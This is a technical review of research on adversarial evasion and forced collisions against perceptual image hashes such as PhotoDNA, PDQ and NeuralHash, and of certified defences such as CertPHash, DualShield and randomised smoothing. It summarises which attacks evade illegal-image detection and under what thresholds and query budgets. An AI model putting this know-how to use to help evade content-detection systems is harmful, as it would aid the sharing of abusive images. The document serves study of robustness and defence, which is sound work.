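Perceptual hashes, like classifiers, are vulnerable to adversarial changes. Researchers have evaded NeuralHash, which contains a neural network, as well as pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA, which do not. But the hand-designed hashes seem to need larger changes than an undefended classifier. Forcing a collision is also hard for an attacker who faces a strict match threshold, sees only the hash's outputs and can make only a few thousand queries. Published success rates for a single hash range from 0% to 100%, mostly because the studies used different thresholds and allowed the attacker different amounts of searching.

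### Why a hash can fail without a network

If someone slowly fades a known picture into an unrelated one, the hash distance from the known picture starts at zero, where the system reports a match, and ends above the threshold, where it does not. The result must change somewhere in between, so two almost identical frames of the fade get opposite results. This happens with any hash that uses a threshold, whether or not it involves training.

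The fade does not show that the boundary is close to the known picture. That depends on how quickly the hash changes. If a change of L2 norm 1 in the image moves the hash's features by at most $L$, a perturbation $\delta$ that moves them past a threshold $\tau$ must satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_2 > \tau / L .$$

A trained network can have a large Lipschitz constant $L$ because ordinary training does not keep it small. The discrete cosine transform in pHash has an $L$ of 1, so it never amplifies a change in its input.

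*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2022) used this property to calculate the smallest perturbation that could evade a version of pHash whose code consists of numbers instead of bits. The hash works on a copy of the image shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. At the paper's loosest threshold for this hash, 1.6, the perturbation to that copy must have a root-mean-square size of at least $1.6/32 = 0.05$, or about 13 steps on the 8-bit scale. An attack on the transform that used only its outputs stayed within twice the minimum for 96% of 1,000 images.

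This is far more than the one or two steps that can fool an undefended classifier, but the picture is still easy to recognise. A higher threshold would require larger changes, but the system would match too many innocent images. At a threshold of 1.6, about 15% of unrelated images already matched something in a database of 100,000.

### Evasion and forced collisions

As in the earlier three-bit example, an attacker can evade a match by flipping whichever bits flip most easily, but must flip particular bits to force a collision. The difference in the number of flips is larger for real codes because they are longer. Unrelated images typically have codes that differ in about half their bits, which is 48 of NeuralHash's 96. If a system requires identical codes for a match, an attacker needs to flip one bit to evade it and about 48 to force a collision.

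A looser threshold makes evasion harder and collisions easier. Two unrelated PDQ codes differ in about 128 of 256 bits. Raising the threshold from 30 to 92 therefore increases the number of flipped bits needed for evasion from 31 to 93, and reduces the number needed for a collision from about 98 to about 36. By bit count alone, a collision should be the easier attack at the higher threshold.

In *Atkscopes*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested both attacks on all four hashes, using their own copies of the algorithms. They attempted evasion on 50 ImageNet photographs and attempted to force collisions on 50 pairs. They set each threshold at the smallest distance between any two of 157 different photographs. The table gives success rates for the version of the attack that kept the L2 norm low, each followed by the average norm.

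| Hash | Match threshold | Evasion | Forced collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 12 of 64 bits | 100%, norm 66.4 | 100%, norm 78.8 |
| PDQ | 92 of 256 bits | 100%, norm 73.0 | 100%, norm 76.6 |
| PhotoDNA | 3,855 (sum of differences) | 100%, norm 46.8 | 100%, norm 77.5 |
| NeuralHash | 17 of 96 bits | 100%, norm 30.6 | 98%, norm 48.6 |

Collisions took more distortion than evasion for every hash, but only slightly more for PDQ. At this threshold, a collision on PDQ requires flipping fewer bits than evasion does, so the distortion needed depends on more than the number of bits to flip.

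The altered pictures kept their content, but the changes were not always subtle. Zhang and colleagues say they prioritized success and speed, and that improving image quality usually means a lower success rate or a slower attack. In one test, searching for about ten times as long reduced the perceptual distance (LPIPS) of PDQ collisions from 0.42 to 0.29. The norms reported for these attacks are upper bounds on the change needed, as are the distances found by attacks on classifiers.

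### NeuralHash and other learned hashes

Anonymous researchers forced collisions on NeuralHash soon after Apple released it in August 2021. Struppek and colleagues then ran the largest test, with full access to the network. They forced collisions for 90.8% of 10,000 images, some of which showed visible changes. They also found that slight perturbations could prevent a match, and that ordinary image edits sometimes did so without optimisation.

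In the table above, evading NeuralHash took less distortion than evading any of the hand-designed hashes. We would expect this if its network amplifies small changes, but the comparison is rough because the images may not have been the same size for every hash. NeuralHash was also the only one of the four on which some attempts to force a collision failed, so a learned hash is not easier to attack in every way.

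Wong, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust to adversarial detection avoidance attacks*, evaded another learned hash, a leading one for copy detection, while keeping the images visually similar. The attack worked even at thresholds too loose for practical use. They estimated that their lowest threshold would wrongly flag almost 45 million images a day on a large messaging service, and their highest about 900 million, or one in five images.

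### pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA

Jain and colleagues tested evasion on PDQ, two versions of pHash and two simpler hashes. The attacker could submit any number of images and see their hash codes, but did not know how the hash worked. For each hash and threshold, the researchers attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs in ten batches. Every attack succeeded except on one image with one of the simpler hashes.

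Jain and colleagues tested PDQ at thresholds from 30 to 90 bits. At 90 bits, a perturbation with a root-mean-square size of 0.10 or less was enough to push 73.3% of the images past the threshold. The same was true of 83.7% of the images for standard pHash at a threshold of 14 bits. A size of 0.10 is about 25 steps on the 8-bit scale, roughly three times the usual 8/255 budget for classifiers, though Jain and colleagues call changes of this size imperceptible. They observed that PDQ seemed to need the most visible changes.

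*Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) extended the experiments to forced collisions and PhotoDNA. It used 30 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and estimated gradients from the hash outputs. On PDQ, with a threshold of 90 bits, the attack forced collisions for all 30 pairs. On PhotoDNA, with a threshold of 1,800, the paper's text reports success for 17 of the 30 pairs, while its tables give 83% to 90% for different versions of the attack.

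If the images were 400 by 400 pixels, as one of their calculations implies, the average distortion in their best results was about 29 steps per pixel value for PDQ and 16 for PhotoDNA. They could make some codes match much more closely, but for PDQ this added heavy visible noise. In their example of evading PhotoDNA, a photograph of a boat stayed clear at a hash distance of 1,800 from the original and was still recognisable at 4,000.

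Transfer attacks work well between classifiers but failed in this study. Prokos and colleagues trained a network to imitate each hash and attacked that network, but none of the resulting images produced a collision on the real hash. They attribute this to how poorly the networks imitated the hashes. A substitute for a classifier needs to reproduce only a few decision boundaries, whereas these had to predict 144 or 256 outputs.

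The difficulty of computing gradients gave PhotoDNA some protection until 2026, when Deryck and colleagues published their mathematical description of an equivalent function. With that description they could optimise images directly. They report success rates at or near 100% for both evasion and forced collisions on a large and varied set of images, in seconds or minutes on a laptop. Some collisions were exact, with identical codes. They describe these images as visually appealing, and say that image quality improves further if the codes only have to be close. They tested the results on PhotoDNA itself and on their own version.

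Deryck and colleagues conclude that PhotoDNA is unreliable for detecting illicit content. Their experiments support this conclusion for an adversary with the skill and knowledge to carry out such an attack. The experiments do not measure how many people who share illegal images mount such attacks, or how well PhotoDNA finds copies that nobody has altered to evade detection.

### The case for robustness

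In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached a very different conclusion. They argue that earlier studies ignored limits that real attackers face. In their tests on 100 ImageNet photographs, the attacker saw only hash outputs and could make about 5,000 queries per image. An attack counted as a success only if the normalised L2 distortion stayed below 0.1.

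No attempt to force a collision succeeded on PhotoDNA, PDQ or NeuralHash. The best evasion attack succeeded on 1% of images for PDQ and 28% for NeuralHash. The PDQ results seem to directly contradict the earlier work.

| Study of PDQ | Evasion threshold | Collision threshold | Search allowed | Evasion | Forced collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 30 to 90 bits | Not tested | Up to 8 million queries | Over 99.9% | Not tested |
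| Prokos and colleagues | Not tested | 90 bits | About 600,000 queries | Not tested | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 92 bits | 92 bits | About 60 to 80 rounds on average, each of which may use many queries | 100% | 100% |
| Madden and colleagues | 77 bits | 25 bits | About 5,000 queries | 1% | 0% |

(The query counts for the first two studies come from Madden and colleagues.)

The studies probably disagree about evasion mainly because they allowed different amounts of searching. Jain and colleagues evaded PDQ on 73% of images with distortion no greater than 0.10, at a threshold harder for the attacker than the 2024 study's. Suitable perturbations therefore exist for most images, but 5,000 queries are too few for these methods to find them. Most images needed only a few percent of the search that Jain and colleagues allowed, but that is still far more than 5,000 queries.

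A service can limit an attacker's queries if it computes hashes on its own servers, where it can also hide the codes and watch for long runs of similar uploads. It cannot limit queries to PDQ, which anyone can run, or to a hash on the attacker's own phone. Madden and colleagues left out white-box attacks because commercial hashes are usually secret, but PDQ is public.

Different thresholds explain much of the disagreement about collisions. From a typical starting distance of 128 bits, Prokos and colleagues had to correct about 38 bits, while Madden and colleagues had to correct about 103. The stricter threshold is closer to real use. Jain and colleagues treat thresholds of 30 and 70 as typical for PDQ. They estimate that a system with 100,000 known images would wrongly flag about 5 million of the 4.5 billion images sent daily on WhatsApp at a threshold of 30, and 1.6 billion at 90. A threshold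 that separates 157 photographs is too loose for billions, because more comparisons produce more close pairs by chance.

Madden and colleagues mainly used a threshold of 10% of the bits for collisions and 30% for evasion, in each case the harder one for the attacker to meet. A real system, however, has to use the same threshold for both. At 10%, evading PDQ would take 26 flipped bits instead of 77. Their results are good evidence that collisions are difficult to force under a strict threshold and a small query budget, but they probably understate how easily an attacker could evade the same system.

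The 2024 study's PhotoDNA result also fits badly with the claim of general robustness, because the best evasion attack succeeded on 92% of images. The distance measure may be partly responsible. The study counted differing bits among PhotoDNA's 1,152, whereas the other studies added up the differences between its 144 numbers. Randomly scrambling the five lowest bits of every number would change about 31% of all the bits, which counts as evasion in the 2024 study. But each number would move by only about 11 on average, and the total difference of about 1,540 would still be a match at a threshold of 1,800. Some of the successful attacks might therefore fail against a system that compares the numbers themselves.

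Other differences remain unexplained. For the same 157 photographs, Prokos and colleagues found that the closest pair had a PhotoDNA distance of 1,809, while Zhang and colleagues found 3,855. Both found 92 for PDQ. The discrepancy matters because a higher matching threshold makes collisions easier and evasion harder. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their collision attack at a threshold of 1,800, it still succeeded every time, but the average L2 norm rose from 77.5 to 95.6, more than twice the 42.8 that Prokos and colleagues reported for their best version.

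It is also unclear whether the studies measure distortion in the same way. Madden and colleagues list a distortion of 0.19 for the PhotoDNA collisions by Prokos and colleagues, well above their own limit of 0.1. If the images were 400 by 400 pixels with three colour values per pixel, the root-mean-square distortion of the same collisions is about 0.06. Researchers would learn more by showing the altered images to viewers than by comparing norms again.

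In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026) suggest that query limits may protect hashes less as search methods improve. They used a language model to revise attack programs and kept the revisions that performed best. On 30 pairs of ImageNet photographs and all four hashes, the resulting forced-collision attacks succeeded at least as often as existing output-only attacks, with substantially fewer queries and less distortion. On a combined score for success, queries and distortion, the best programs improved on the initial programs by 34% to 41% for pHash, PDQ and NeuralHash, but by only 8% for PhotoDNA.

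### Simple countermeasures

Besides loosening the threshold, a service could add altered copies of images to its database. Jain and colleagues tested this by making 50 altered versions of each of 100 images. The versions' codes typically differed from one another by about the match threshold, so storing some of them would not reliably catch the rest.

A service could also wait for several matches before it flags an account, as Apple planned to do. Jain and colleagues modelled users who each share 1,000 images, including, for offenders, 100 illegal images that they have altered. Offenders were about as likely as innocent users to reach a given number of matches, because nearly all the matches came from chance resemblances, which both groups had at similar rates. The result assumes that offenders alter every illegal image, and would be different if they sometimes forgot.

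Madden and colleagues proposed flipping some of a hash's bits at random as a defense. They argue that gradients estimated from a hash function's outputs are already unreliable, because hashes vary irregularly when an image changes slightly, and that extra randomness makes the estimates worse. With a tenth of the bits flipped, the highest evasion rate fell from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash.

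This defence resembles the random defences for classifiers that later failed when attackers averaged over many draws. The test used the same attacks and small query budget as the tests on the undefended hashes, so it gives little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to the randomness. The defence would also cause a system that requires identical codes to miss even unaltered copies, since a tenth of NeuralHash's bits is about ten.

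### DINOHash

DINOHash is a learned 96-bit hash for tracing AI-generated images. The workshop abstract *DINOHash* (2025) presents it as resistant to adversarial attack, and *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* describes the training and the test. The hash starts from DINOv2, a network that produces general-purpose image features, and adds adversarial training.

The researchers first trained the network only to give an altered image the same code as the unaltered one. This failed because the network learned to give every image the same code. In the final version, they trained it to give the altered image the code that the original network gave the unaltered image, so different pictures kept different codes.

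Under a white-box attack, DINOHash scored 62.0% with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and 64.8% with 8/255, while NeuralHash scored 0.1% and 0.0%. The paper does not clearly define the score. If it is the share of bits that stay the same, 62% means that about 60 of 96 bits agree, compared with about 48 for two unrelated images. A typical attacked copy would then differ in about 36 bits, far more than the eight that the paper gives as an example of a threshold. If the score is instead the share of images that still match, the attack evaded DINOHash on more than a third of them.

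The higher score at the larger budget also suggests that the search was not thorough, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can use every perturbation allowed at 4/255 and should do at least as well. The attacker had full access to the network but used the same kind of attack as in training, run for longer. DINOHash did much better than NeuralHash against that attack, but the result does not establish how it would fare against a different search. The paper's claim that adversarial training makes both evasion and collisions extremely difficult goes too far.

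The same paper argues that hashes are inherently harder to attack than classifiers because an attacker has to change only one of a classifier's 1,000 outputs, but at least 500 bits of a 1,000-bit hash. In its tests, longer hashes lowered the attack's success rate. But evading a match requires changing half the bits only if the match threshold is that loose. If hashes that differ by up to 100 bits count as a match, changing 101 bits is enough, and if only identical hashes match, changing one bit is enough.

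### RD-PHash

In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues tried to strengthen pHash and PDQ without any training. In both hashes, a few waves carry most of the picture's content, and the rest are weak and lie close to the cut-off that decides their bits. An attacker can therefore flip many bits, like the first bit in the earlier three-bit example, with little visible change.

RD-PHash replaces the wave strengths with fixed random mixtures of them, then turns the mixtures into bits. The mixing preserves the total energy but spreads it more evenly. For example, if two waves have strengths of 10 and 0.2 and the cut-off is zero, a change of just over 0.2 flips the second bit. One possible mixture, their sum and difference each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, gives 7.2 and 6.9, so flipping the easier bit now takes a change of about 6.9.

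In attacks with the same L2 budget, RD-PHash had up to 71% fewer flipped bits than other versions of these hashes, including CertPHash, which was trained to give provable guarantees. On 1,000 unaltered images, RD-PHash's codes were almost as varied as the original codes, so the gain did not come from making all codes alike.

The test was adaptive because the white-box attacker knew the mixture and the threshold and could optimise against them. However, it relied on existing kinds of attack, and other researchers may find better ones. The main result is a count of flipped bits, which is less informative than the share of images that evade a match. For example, if an attack flips 60 bits without the defence and 20 with it, the defence stops the attack at a threshold of 30 but not at a threshold of 10.

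Jiang and colleagues did not test forced collisions, reasoning that evasion generally takes less distortion and is therefore the more demanding test of a hash. This reasoning is sound for strict thresholds, but the near tie between the two attacks for PDQ at 92 bits suggests that a system with a loose threshold needs a separate collision test.

### Responses from Apple, Meta and Microsoft

Jain and colleagues report that when researchers obtained the NeuralHash model from Apple's software in 2021, Apple called this "expected behavior". According to Madden and colleagues, Apple has since updated the algorithm and kept the details of the latest version confidential. Zhang and colleagues attacked a copy taken from what they describe as recent Apple software, so the update may not have removed the weakness.

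Prokos and colleagues point out that Meta's specification for PDQ warns users not to expect it to resist deliberate attacks. They disclosed their results to Facebook and Microsoft and did not publish their attack code. Their paper mentions no reply from either company, though one or both may have responded.

Microsoft's published terms for its PhotoDNA service restrict access to the algorithm, the database and the results of scans. These restrictions make it harder to test an altered image, but they have been less effective since a copy of the algorithm leaked in 2021. Human review also protects against forced collisions, because a reviewer can see that a flagged picture is harmless. It does not help with evasion, because reviewers never see images that fail to match.

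## Proofs that small changes cannot alter a label or a match

When an attack fails, a better one might still have succeeded. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A small network labelled a handwritten 8 correctly, and projected gradient descent found no adversarial example with an epsilon of 0.1, even after 200 steps from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of that size that made the network output "2".

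A proof covers every perturbation within the budget, including those that no known attack would find. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound. For one CIFAR-10 network discussed below, the bounds at a budget of 8/255 are 35.1% and 36.4%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 1.3 percentage points.

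A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves that the label cannot change or finds an adversarial example. A conservative verifier is faster but sometimes fails to certify an image that has no adversarial example.

### Carrying intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. For example, an image might have only two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 0.5. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, each value lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the first layer computes their sum and their difference, $x_1 - x_2$, the sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the difference between −0.2 and 0.2.

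Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The range of the sum stays the same, but the difference now runs from 0 to 0.2. Suppose the last layer computes the correct label's lead over the other label as the sum, minus the difference after the ReLU, minus 0.65. The unaltered image has a lead of 0.35. To find the worst case, interval bound propagation combines the smallest sum with the largest difference, which gives $0.8 - 0.2 - 0.65 = -0.05$. Because this bound is below zero, the method cannot certify the image.

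In fact the image has no adversarial example within this budget. The sum is 0.8 only when both pixel values are 0.4, and the difference is then 0, not 0.2. The lowest lead an attacker can reach is 0.15. The bound is too pessimistic because the method treats the two ranges as independent, although both depend on the same pixels.

For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$, the rule for the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each range is

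$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix with all its minus signs removed. For a ReLU, one simply applies it to both ends of the range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

The formula overestimates the ranges more as the network gets deeper. If a network applies the sum-and-difference layer twice, without a ReLU, it outputs exactly twice each original pixel value, so the true half-width is 0.2, but the formula gives 0.4. Each further pair of layers doubles the ratio between the two, so after ten layers the computed ranges are 32 times as wide as the true ones.

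### Tighter bounds

CROWN and the verifiers that build on it carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. For each number they keep one formula that is never above it and one that is never below it. In the example, the difference $d$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and over that range its value after the ReLU never exceeds $0.5d + 0.1$. Substituting this into the lead gives

$$\text{lead} \ \ge\ (x_1 + x_2) - 0.5(x_1 - x_2) - 0.1 - 0.65 \ =\ 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.75 .$$

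The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.05, which occurs when both pixel values are 0.4. This is above zero, so the image is certified. The bound improved because keeping the pixel values in the formula let parts of the sum and the difference cancel.

Verifiers can close the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch-and-bound. If the difference is negative, the lead is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.65$, and if it is positive, the lead is $2x_2 - 0.65$. Both have a minimum of 0.15, which is the exact answer. But each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Researchers set a time limit and count an image as uncertified if the verifier doesn't finish in time.

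### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Adversarial training does not usually produce networks that are easy to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a seven-layer network this way on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 41.6%, but the verifier, with up to ten minutes per image, certified none of the first 500 test images. Many of these images may have no adversarial example, but the verifier could not prove it in time.

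Certified training includes the bounds in the loss. Gowal and colleagues computed the usual loss from the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label. The result is at least as high as any loss an attacker could cause, and lowering it also favours weights that keep the ranges narrow. They combined this with the ordinary loss and raised the budget slowly from zero, because training was otherwise unstable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval bounds alone then certified 31.6% of the test images. A much slower solver raised this only to 32.0%, because training had adapted the network to interval bounds.

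Tighter bounds tend to work worse during training, even though they certify more images afterwards. According to De Palma, the loosest bounds give a smoother loss, which is easier to minimise. However, networks trained with them have low accuracy on unaltered images. Newer methods therefore use a weighted average of the result of an attack and the interval bound, with a weight that can be set anywhere from pure adversarial training to pure interval training.

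De Palma added a second, adversarially trained network as a teacher, and the first network learned to imitate its internal features. At 2/255 this raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255 certified accuracy barely changed and is now 35.1%, about three points above the 2018 result. The networks are still small by current standards, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) again uses the standard seven-layer design.

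### Networks with limited sensitivity

Another approach is to build a network whose output cannot change by more than its input does. As with the earlier bound for hashes, if the score difference $f(x)$ of a two-label classifier has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$, no perturbation with an L2 norm below $|f(x)|/K$ can change the label. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid $K$, but for an ordinary network this $K$ is usually so large that the guaranteed radius is too small to be useful.

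Dividing the outputs of the sum-and-difference layer by $\sqrt{2}$ avoids this, because the layer then preserves L2 distances exactly. Its constant is 1, and so is the constant of any stack of such layers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks from matrices with this property and scaled them up to two billion parameters. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such designs by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that computing the certificate then takes a single pass through the network.

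### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no information about the inside of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, have the network label the noisy copy, and repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier outputs the label with the most votes. If that label wins each vote with probability $p$, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

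$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the outcome. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability $p$.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. If an attacker spreads a perturbation of that norm evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, each value changes by about 0.76/255, less than one 8-bit step. The added noise has a standard deviation of about 127 steps.

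The proof is based on the arrangement of labels in which the winning label would lose votes fastest. A perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies in one direction, and the winning label loses the most votes if its region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. In the example, 1% of the copies lie beyond the boundary, so it must be 1.16 away from the original image. A shift of 0.5 reduces the winning share from 99% to 91%, and a shift of 1.16 reduces it to one half. The winning label loses votes no faster under any other arrangement, so the formula holds for any base classifier, however irregular its boundaries.

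Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower bound on its probability. The procedure has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a radius that is too large. It took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on their graphics card.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ votes agree, the lower bound on $p$ at this confidence level is only $0.001^{1/n}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.75 and 100,000 certify 1.91, so using a thousand times as much computation multiplies the radius by about two and a half.

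Labelling an image without certifying it takes much less computation. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds. The classifier abstains when the leading label is not far enough ahead to rule out chance. At a noise level of 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which cannot change the true winner but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier abstains.

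Adding more noise makes it possible to certify larger radii but destroys image detail. The classifier with a noise level of 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. The classifier with a noise level of 1 had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.

Later versions remove the noise before the network labels each copy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) uses a diffusion model for this and trains the classifier to cope with the model's errors in estimating the noise. It reports the best L2 certified accuracies to date on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method resembles the purification defences whose published robustness collapsed, but its guarantee comes from the vote and does not depend on the strength of the attacks used to test it.

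### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The table gives results for each type of guarantee. The attack figures come from AutoAttack on the same networks.

| Source | Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| De Palma | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
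| De Palma | ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | L-infinity, 1/255 | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 | 92.7% | Not reported | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 0.14 | 57.0% | Not reported | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | Not reported | 22.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1 | 57% | Not reported | 37% |

The 81.7% is for a much smaller perturbation budget than the 64.4%. A perturbation of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an L2 norm of 0.43, three times the certified radius of 0.14. At a radius of 0.42, the same network's certified accuracy is 55.8%.

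The last two rows have the same radius but different guarantees. Smoothing certified more images in 2019 than the two-billion-parameter network did in 2026, but its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong and takes 100,000 passes per image to compute. Cohen and colleagues also tested only 500 photographs.

For De Palma's networks, the gap between the last two columns is small, especially at 8/255. The gap between these networks and the best adversarially trained one is larger. That network has 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, about twice the certified 35.1%. Nobody knows how much of that difference is robustness that verifiers cannot prove and how much comes from adversarial examples that attacks have missed.

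Proofs compare even less favourably with attack tests on full-size ImageNet photographs. The leading network classifies 59.7% of images correctly under attack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. On a 224 by 224 image, such a perturbation can have an L2 norm of up to 6.1, about twice the radius of 3 at which Cohen and colleagues certified an accuracy of 12%.

### CertPHash

Yang and colleagues applied certified training to perceptual hashes in a system called CertPHash. They train a neural network to output the codes that PhotoDNA, PDQ or NeuralHash gives to each image, so the guarantees apply to the new network and not to the hash it imitates. The loss has three terms:

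- The anti-evasion term is an upper bound on how far a perturbed image's code can be from the correct one.
- The anti-collision term uses a lower bound on the distance between the codes of two different images when both are perturbed. It adds a penalty if that distance could fall below the match threshold.
- The functionality term keeps the bounds narrow while the budget rises from zero, then fades out.

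To certify an image against evasion, a verifier bounds the codes of all its perturbed versions and checks that they would all still match. To check for collisions, it works backwards from a code to a region that contains every input with a matching code, then tests whether the regions for different images overlap. The collision check takes so much computation that Yang and colleagues ran it only on handwritten digits, with a four-layer network.

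| Training | Certified against evasion at 8/255 | Certified against collision |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | COCO photographs, 64 by 64 pixels, PhotoDNA codes | MNIST digits, 28 by 28 pixels, PDQ codes |
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 0.01% | 0% |
| CertPHash, trained at 8/255 | 100% | 95.4% |

The collision result is the weaker of the two. It covers only pairs of test digits, not every picture an attacker might start from. The backward search was also limited to changes of at most 96/255 from each image, and the 95.4% does not guarantee resistance to changes that large. In a separate test, gradient attacks that changed pixel values by up to about 13/255 forced collisions for 21% of the digits.

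Yang and colleagues tested robustness to ordinary edits but did not try to prove it. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that an edited copy is closer to its original than an unrelated image is, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over 16 kinds of edit to COCO photographs, CertPHash averaged 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash. CertPHash stayed above 0.95 for rotations of up to 32 degrees but fell to 0.84 when a crop kept half the width and height.

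That comparison used a network trained at 1/255, which is certified against evasion for only 79.5% of photographs at 8/255. It also favoured CertPHash, which had been trained on similar edits. In a test on explicit images and photographs of faces, the network trained at 8/255 averaged 0.911, compared with 0.802 for NeuralHash. It was also certified against evasion on all 6,000 explicit images.

A certificate against evasion is informative only alongside a collision rate, because a hash that gives every picture the same code cannot be evaded. *Double Down on Defense* tested both kinds of CertPHash network on unrelated photographs, counting two codes as a match if at most 20% of their bits differed. The PhotoDNA version matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs and the PDQ version matched all of them. Yang and colleagues had trained the PDQ version on handwritten digits, which may explain why it failed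 on photographs. Black-box attacks and mild edits never evaded the PDQ version, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because it also matched every unrelated pair. White-box attacks still evaded it 94.7% of the time.

### DualShield

*Double Down on Defense* introduces DualShield, which protects an existing hash without retraining it. Before publishing an image, a platform adds a perturbation of up to 16/255 that makes it harder to alter later copies enough to cross the match threshold. When someone uploads an image, the platform adds noise to both the upload and the stored image and compares their codes. It repeats this 5,000 times with new noise and takes a majority vote. The smoothing formula then gives a radius within which no change to the upload can turn a match into a non-match.

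The average certified L2 radius was about 0.30 for each of eight hashes, on images of 512 by 512 pixels. Each image has 786,432 values, so a perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.086/255, less than a tenth of one 8-bit step. An attacker who saves the image in the usual 8-bit format can change values only by whole steps, and changing about 5,800 of them by one step already reaches the certified radius.

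Seven of the eight hashes had the same average certified radius, 0.2993. This is the largest radius that 5,000 unanimous votes can certify at a noise level of 0.1, so the hashes may differ in robustness in ways this test could not measure. The guarantee for each pair also has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, which matters to a platform that compares millions of pairs.

The attack tests used perturbations over a hundred times larger than the certified radius, with L2 norms of 40, 90 and 180. Averaged over the eight hashes and three budgets, white-box evasion succeeded 98.6% of the time on the original hashes, 43.8% with the vote alone and 11.8% with both parts of DualShield. With both parts, the success rate was 0.09% at a norm of 40, about 11 steps per value, and 30.8% at 180, where the pictures were badly degraded.

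The proof does not cover changes of this size, so these figures have the same weakness as other results from a defence's own designers. The white-box attack ran for 300 steps with three restarts, but its description does not include averaging gradients over the random noise, which helped to break earlier random defences. The 11.8% may therefore be too low.

DualShield also assumes that attackers see only the hardened image. This could hold for a photographer's new picture or a newly generated image, but not for an illegal image that was circulating before a platform found it, because an attacker can start from an unhardened copy. Hardening can also be visible. For DINOHash, the SSIM between the original and hardened images averaged 0.70.

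### Changes that the guarantees leave out

All of these certificates cover changes to pixel values up to a stated norm, and many everyday edits exceed it. The sixteen-step brightening mentioned earlier has an L2 norm of about 24 on a 224 by 224 photograph, roughly twenty times the radius in the smoothing example. Rotating or cropping a picture can also produce a change with a very large norm.

Protection against small perturbations can make a hash worse at matching mildly edited copies. *Double Down on Defense* measured how often such copies escaped a match. For SSCD, a learned hash for detecting copies, the rate rose from 0.5% to 23.6% after DualShield was added, mainly because of cropping and rotation. For the PhotoDNA version of CertPHash, it fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. DualShield also offers no proof against forced collisions and was not tested against them beyond a count of natural collisions.

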